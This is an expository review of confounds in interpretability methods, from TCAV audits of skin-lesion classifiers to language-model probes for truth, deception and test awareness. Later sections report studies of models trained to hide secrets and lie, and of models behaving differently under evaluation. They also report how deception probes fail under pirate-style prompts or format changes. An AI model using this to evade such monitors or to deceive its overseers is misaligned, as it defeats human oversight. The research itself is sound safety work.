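TCAV found the concept in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls and in none of the four vision transformers. Much of its deficit may therefore be specific to vision transformers or to the layers the researchers chose. They used logistic regression to find the directions and did not try mean differences. A common software version of TCAV, run with its default settings, did not find the concept in any of the three controls they tested it on.

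Retraining changed TCAV's results a lot, as it did for the heart-rhythm networks. One likely reason is that every run gave a score of exactly 0 or 1 in the last layers of two of the three architectures. The audit's higher agreement may come partly from testing every classifier on the same generated pictures, including any flaws in them.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The audit also needs to avoid finding concepts that a classifier never learned. To test this, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so that it couldn't learn what distinguishes melanoma. In the first test, its largest response was 0.091, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, partly because its logit barely varied for any picture. After they divided each classifier's responses by how much its logit varied on real pictures, the shuffled classifier's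 largest response was about half the median for the melanoma classifiers.

They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels. Across all 18, 13% of the audit's tests found a significant positive effect. A classifier trained this way still computes an output from the picture, and that output may well change when the picture gets darker or more blotchy. The significance test treats each generated sequence of pictures as a separate observation, so with enough sequences it can detect a consistent response in one classifier, whether or not that response has anything to do with melanoma.

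The rule for passing a control was also too lenient, since four of the 18 shuffled classifiers would have passed as detectors of pigmentation and one as a detector of pigment network. Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a margin by subtracting the largest response to any other concept from the response to the intended one, then dividing the difference by the variation in the classifier's logit. For pigment network and vascular structures, every matched control had a larger margin than every shuffled classifier. The controls for regression structures had passed the rule, but their margins were close to zero, meaning they responded almost as strongly to another concept.

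The comparison supports the finding that raising the pigmentation number increases the melanoma classifiers' melanoma logit, which happened in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. For the six classifiers in the main analysis, the average response was about 1.01 times the normal variation in the logit, compared with 0.23 for the shuffled classifiers. Most of the shuffled classifiers also responded more to pigmentation than to anything else, so the size of the response is better evidence than its rank.

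### When a generated change alters several concepts

An edit measures the effect of a concept only if it changes that concept alone, and the generator's edits also changed other concepts. Rahman and colleagues checked this with a second network that measures all seven concepts in a picture. Raising the pigmentation number increased measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, streaks by 3.2 and the blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The veil figure may look especially large because veils vary so little among ordinary pictures, but a response to the pigmentation edit could clearly be a response to streaks or the veil.

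They tried to separate these effects by fitting a linear model to the changes in the pictures and in the melanoma logit. The change in the veil accounted for only 3–18% of the response. Pigmentation and overall colour accounted for more, but all the measured changes together explained only 10–29% of the variation in the logit. In the 31 sequences where measured pigmentation rose more than any other concept, the logit still increased by about 2. The veil is therefore unlikely to explain the whole response, but the generator could have changed something unmeasured.

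The labels are another possible source of error, because the same network had labelled the pictures for both the generator and the matched controls, and a systematic mistake could make the two agree. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with labels from their second network, and the audit found the right concept in all 12 controls. They had too few matched pairs to test regression structures.

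However, both neural networks had learned from the same expert-labelled photographs, so they could share mistakes. On 200 photographs from another centre, the second neural network ranked an atypical pigment network above a typical one only 58% of the time, when chance is 50%. Eight successful controls for "pigment network" are therefore weak evidence that the audit can detect the irregular form that worries dermatologists. The researchers note that they know what each control was trained to detect, but not which features it uses.

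A method that passes every control may still be wrong about the classifier an auditor cares about. The linear model and the audit both found the concept in all 16 of the first set of matched controls, but they gave different results for the melanoma classifiers. In the linear model, vascular structures had the largest effect and regression structures lowered the melanoma output. In the audit, pigmentation had the largest effect, regression structures raised the output, and vascular structures had little effect.

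Matching made the controls easier for the linear model, because it removed most of the correlation between the chosen concept and the others. The melanoma classifiers learned from pictures in which the concepts occur together, so there the linear model has to separate their effects. The audit has a different weakness, because raising the vascular number also reduced other concepts, which lowered the melanoma output and hid part of the response to vascular structures. The linear model may therefore have been more accurate for vascular structures. The researchers could not explain why the two methods gave opposite signs for regression structures.

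## The same problem in language models: truth, deception and character traits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of activations for each token at every layer. An analyst can look for a truth or kindness direction in these activations much as she would look for a stripes direction in an image network. She uses a linear probe or a mean difference, but with two sets of texts instead of pictures, and she usually takes the activations at the last token or averages them over a reply. Researchers usually use the direction to score new texts, by taking its dot product with their activations, or to steer the model. They rarely compute TCAV scores with it.

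The contrasting texts for truth are usually true and false statements. For deception, they are often replies that follow an instruction to be honest or to lie, and for character traits they can be stories about people with opposite traits. Each contrast has its own confounds. False statements may contain less familiar combinations of words, deceptive replies may be longer, and stories about cruelty use different words from stories about compassion.

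Whether the model wrote the text itself is a confound with no obvious counterpart in photographs. Researchers often prefill a reply, meaning they insert ready-made text as if the model had written it. The model may then be processing a sentence it would almost never have generated, and its activations can reflect how unlikely that sentence was.

### Early warnings

Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned that a flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. As a control task, they gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have encoded labels that the researchers invented afterwards, so accuracy on this task shows how much the probe can memorise. They recommended probes that do much better on the real task than on the control. But a probe that relies on a confound can easily pass this check. For example, a simple probe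 that detects an instruction to lie would do very well at telling honest replies from deceptive ones and badly at predicting random labels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that ranked highest along a direction seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers ranked sentences from a different dataset. An analyst with only one dataset would have confidently named the direction after the theme they saw, and might well have been wrong.

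Farquhar and colleagues (2023) examined a method for finding a truth direction without labels. It searches for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. When they added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana", to the texts at random, the method tended to find a direction for the added word instead. Many properties besides truth can take opposite values in a pair of texts, and nothing in the method favors truth over the others.

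### Truth and negation

Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained to recognise true statements could fail on negated versions of the same statements. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one containing "not". Let $a$ be 1 if the city and country in the statement belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 if they don't. Then

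$$a = t\,n .$$

In statements without "not", $a$ and $t$ are always equal, so a probe trained only on those statements could be tracking either. In negated statements $a = -t$, so a probe that tracks $a$ gets them all wrong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 1 for ordinary statements and close to 0 for negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both.

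An AUROC close to 0 is more informative than one of 0.5. The probe still separates true from false statements almost perfectly, but with the wrong sign, so it must be responding to something whose relationship to truth reverses under negation, plausibly whether the city and country belong together.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, suggested that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues show that it can also depend on the layer within a single model. The obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, which makes $a$ uncorrelated with $t$.

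Balancing negation doesn't help with other changes of format. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones with the lie somewhere in the middle. Ending the conversations with the same instruction to think about truth and lies in them helped considerably.

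### Probes that detect an instruction to lie

A widely used deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They prefilled the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Using identical statements removes the reply's topic, wording and length as confounds. They also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe would usually not see whether it was true. But the instruction is now the only difference between the two sets, so the training data can't show whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or just the word "deceptive".

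Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes while varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect intent instead of content, but probes that detected the wording of the instructions would produce the same result.

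Their results suggest that the default probe missed a lot of deception in new datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689 across ten datasets of deceptive replies. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as fact, its AUROC was 0.374. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised that to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average across all ten to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. By contrast, probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so near-perfect performance on familiar data is evidently easy to get.

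Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found more direct evidence that such probes detect the instruction. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer 1,000 factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. A lie detector should classify a correct answer as honest, but the probe for the largest model distinguished these replies from honest ones almost as well as it did real lies (AUROC 0.998 versus 1.000). Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting a failed intention to deceive, but the simpler explanation is that it detects the instruction.

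The probes also transferred badly between datasets. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters:

| Training data | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

As with negation, the very low values imply that something that accompanied lying in the first dataset accompanied honesty in MASK. It was probably not the model's uncertainty about its next word, because the AUROC fell by at most 0.004 when Kumar removed the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict.

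The probe also failed when the model was asked to write like a pirate, a robot or a poet. In the largest model, the probe's average AUROC over eight styles was 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average for the other four was 0.983, and Kumar concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data. However, the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without any of the styles already scored 0.921, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Kumar also acknowledges that the improved probe may still be detecting the instruction, only more robustly.

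One way to avoid this confound is to train probes on lies that nobody requested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on such lies were almost perfect at detecting instructed ones, while probes trained on instructed lies did less well at detecting spontaneous ones. The difference would make sense if probes learn to rely on the instruction when their training examples include one.

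Transfer to a new dataset is a useful check, but it only rules out confounds that are absent or reversed in that dataset. Transfer to a new model has the same limitation. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception detector built on the model Qwen that also worked on two other model families. The models were all given the same kinds of text, so any difference in length or prompt structure could have transferred too. The paper's experiments could not separate deception from length for one of the models, Phi-3.

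### False statements in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It collected 8,916 replies from three models. The models answered each question correctly as a helpful assistant and falsely in character.

Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore prefilled both true and false answers after the same character instruction.

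They also built a test in which the true answer always breaks a rule. For example, the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that detects obedience instead of honesty will score "[11]" as more honest. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes, again for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training contrast | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Truth breaks a rule |
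|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or lying reply, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| As above, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

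The last row is the researchers' own probe. A third of its training examples are yes/no questions with an order to answer incorrectly. Both answers appear as prefilled replies, labelled by whether they are true, so in these examples the true answer always goes against the order. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to produce it. The scores for characters are better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. But there too the true answer goes against the instruction, as in the examples they used to train the probe.

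Removing the known confounds may leave others. In the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the test with brackets and on two tests covering how likely a reply was and what a character privately believed. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. The researchers conclude that more confounds probably remain.

These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracked the beliefs of a character the model was playing would fail by this standard, but it might suit someone who wants to know whether the character is sincere. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceitful character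 is deceiving anyone. They add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so a reply that contradicts its earlier ones may be honest. And a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of misleading them.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Deception labels can therefore be as unreliable as the veil labels in the skin-lesion experiment. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels by training 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something. One version believes the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates her diary into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. These models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could keep only the cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

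Probes that worked when a prompt told a model to lie did much worse on these models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the honest-or-dishonest instruction probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. The instruction probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent. But the researchers had set the cut-off score using ordinary conversations, and it no longer suited these models.

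To test whether the training caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues took models that hadn't had this training and gave them the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably caused its failure on the trained models. The instruction probe was still close to chance, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie even without the training.

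A separate language model that read both the reasoning and the reply did best, at 0.82. The comparison is partly unfair to the probes, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

### Prompts that look like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so researchers also look for a direction for "this is a test". They usually compare benchmark questions with real user requests. Benchmark questions are often multiple-choice, and *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) notes earlier findings that test prompts are usually longer and more structured than real ones.

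*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one. The study matched benchmark questions and user requests by length and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model then rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions without changing what the user wanted, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout. It also classified none of the informal test prompts as tests.

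Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It classified 7.2% of the reformatted user requests and 100% of the informal test prompts as tests. This is a large improvement, but the new prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. All the informal test prompts were opening lines from one collection of dialogues, and a single model had rewritten all the reformatted requests. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources would show whether it had learned anything more general.

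*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test, for instance by mentioning a benchmark, and the other presents it as ordinary use. This removes layout as a confound, but the direction could still represent talk about tests, which would make it of little use for finding out whether a model recognises an unannounced test.

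A confounded probe can also mislead researchers who use it as a tool. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* makes test prompts look more natural by generating seven rewrites of each and keeping the one a probe scores as most like ordinary use. If the probe responds mainly to layout, this procedure will remove headings and lists, and the probe's score will improve whether or not the model still recognises the test.

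### A thousand directions from stories

Work on character traits has gone furthest in matching the texts. For *From Stories to Features*, language models wrote stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite traits, such as warmth and coldness, with 1,000 stories for each side. Every story has a partner with the same characters, setting, genre and language, and only the trait is meant to differ. The researchers then computed mean-difference directions. This method should remove topic and format from the directions almost completely, and it cost only about $500.

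The neighbouring directions for warmth and empathy are about 19 degrees apart in Qwen3-8B. In the split-half test, the two versions of a single concept's direction were typically only about 6 degrees apart. After adjustment for the smaller samples in that test, every direction's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated sampling error, so the 1,036 directions are distinct.

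But this test can't show that the directions have the right names. If someone swapped the labels "warmth" and "empathy", every number in the test would stay the same. Both halves also contain the same confounds. If warm characters usually get a happy ending in both halves, the two versions of the warmth direction will match even though both are partly about happy endings.

Changing the author of the stories was a harder test and moved the directions much further. Two language models had each written half the stories. In Qwen3-8B, directions for the same concept computed from the two authors' stories had a median similarity of 0.870, an angle of about 30 degrees. So changing the author typically turned a direction more than changing "warmth" to "empathy" did. The directions from one author's stories still classified the other's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993. A direction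 can evidently depend a good deal on the author and still identify the trait.

Wording is another possible confound. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the partner stories about hiding one. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs could usually tell the two sides apart, with a median AUROC of 0.986. For ten pairs of story sets, the researchers replaced the 60 most telling words with neutral ones and recomputed the directions. Eight stayed close to the originals, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, while the similarity for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. Most directions don't depend on a handful of words, though hundreds of less obvious words could still contribute.

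Most of the pairs contrast something good with something bad, which may be a more serious problem. The largest component that the 1,036 directions share runs from good to bad, and in Llama-3.1-8B the direction for "earning trust" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with it. Matching the characters and setting can't remove this component, because it is part of the contrast. Separating warmth from goodness would require stories about people who have only one of the two, such as charming swindlers and brusque surgeons who save lives.

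They also searched real conversations and web pages for passages that scored highly along each direction, then used a language model to check the highest-ranked ones. About half were judged to contain a clear example of the concept. This shows that the directions work outside the stories, but also that a high score is weak evidence that any single passage contains the concept. The researchers warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

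Scores for individual tokens are noisier still. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dog in a car mirror in which the dog scored fairly highly for "person". In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of tokens from pictures without it. Using only the most extreme scores made detection more accurate in both images and text. This reduces noise, but a confound that usually accompanies the concept could also produce extreme scores.

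### Steering and erasure

A probe can detect something that the model never uses, so researchers often check a direction by intervening on it. While the model runs, they either add the direction to the activations (steering) or remove the part of the activations that lies along it (erasure). If the output changes as expected, the direction has an effect.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for character traits, which they call persona vectors. Their software turns a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into instructions that encourage or discourage it. It then takes the model's mean activations for the replies given under each set of instructions and subtracts the "discourage" mean from the "encourage" mean. Adding the resulting vector made models more sycophantic. This shows convincingly that the vector can control behavior, but a vector that mixes the trait with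 a confound can also produce the expected change.

Suppose one activation measures a concept, another measures a confound, and the output equals the confound activation. Suppose also that the proposed concept direction is (1, 0.5). Adding this direction twice raises the output by 1. Erasing it from an input with activations (1, 1) leaves (−0.2, 0.4), so the output falls from 1 to 0.4. Both interventions appear to confirm that the concept affects the output, although only the confound does.

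Erasure experiments on awareness of being tested face the same difficulty. Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently during tests and, as Devbunova reports, found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This shows that the direction affects the behaviour, but it could represent some cue that the model uses to recognise tests rather than awareness of being tested.

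Comparing the direction with random ones helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. *From Stories to Features* did this with prompts containing a string of odd characters designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-8B away from directions such as "harmful-content generation" reduced the harmfulness of its replies from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on which direction was used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the concept directions reduced the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random directions had almost no effect.

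However, a random direction is unlikely to contain the confound. Many of the trait directions share a component for good and bad, so steering with a direction that separates good product reviews from bad ones would be more informative. If that worked equally well, it would be hard to justify the name "harmful-content generation".

Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering varied greatly from one input to another, and that part of it could come from irrelevant preferences, such as a preference for the answer labelled "A". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering vectors made from different prompt formats for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If several directions produce the named behaviour, that effect alone can't identify the right one.

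Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified a further problem with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one input's activations into another's. Suppose a model has two activations. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, and the second determines the output but is zero for every ordinary input. An input with the concept has activations (1, 0), and one without it has (0, 0). If a researcher copies only the part along the direction (1, 1) from the input with the concept to the one without it, the latter's activations become (0.5, 0.5) and the output changes. The direction seems to carry the concept to the output, although the concept never affects the output on ordinary inputs. Software that searches for the direction with the largest effect is likely to find mixtures like this. The mean difference here is (1, 0), and patching along it would correctly have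 no effect.

The most useful steering experiments also test for changes that the concept should not cause. Steering faces along the "necktie" direction added glasses too, which exposed a confound. For a "deception" direction, an analyst could ask the model to follow harmless formatting rules and see whether steering made it break them. If it did, the direction would probably include disobedience. When a concept is easy to change in the text, as with the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, analysts can also edit the input.

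### When a correlate is enough

Some researchers reply that a probe can be useful whatever it represents. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a probe is one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, and it doesn't matter if the probe responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. Kumar similarly suggests using instruction detectors to flag models that have been given deceptive instructions, even when their answers are correct. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose a probe for the kind of deception that worries them. Probes are also faster and use less computation than methods that make a model write long answers, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) points out.

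A lie-detecting probe can be useful even if most of the replies it flags are honest. Cooney and colleagues repeated the evaluation of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe and corrected an error in how the original code set the cut-off. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies, down from at least 96%, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. If 100 out of a million replies were lies, the probe would flag about 73 of them along with nearly 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of the flagged replies would be lies. But a reviewer who read only the flagged replies would find almost three quarters of the lies by reading about 1% of all replies.

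This argument holds only if the confound correlates with lying wherever people use the probe. The evidence from new datasets is discouraging, and even an instruction to write like a pirate can break the correlation. A developer can measure how well a probe works on a deployed model's replies if someone can reliably label a sample of them. Without such labels, the developer has to rely on some understanding of what the probe detects.

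The ambitious hope is to state with, say, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A probe that detects only a correlate of lying can't support that claim, because a model could hold the belief without showing the correlate. The best probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to keep secrets.
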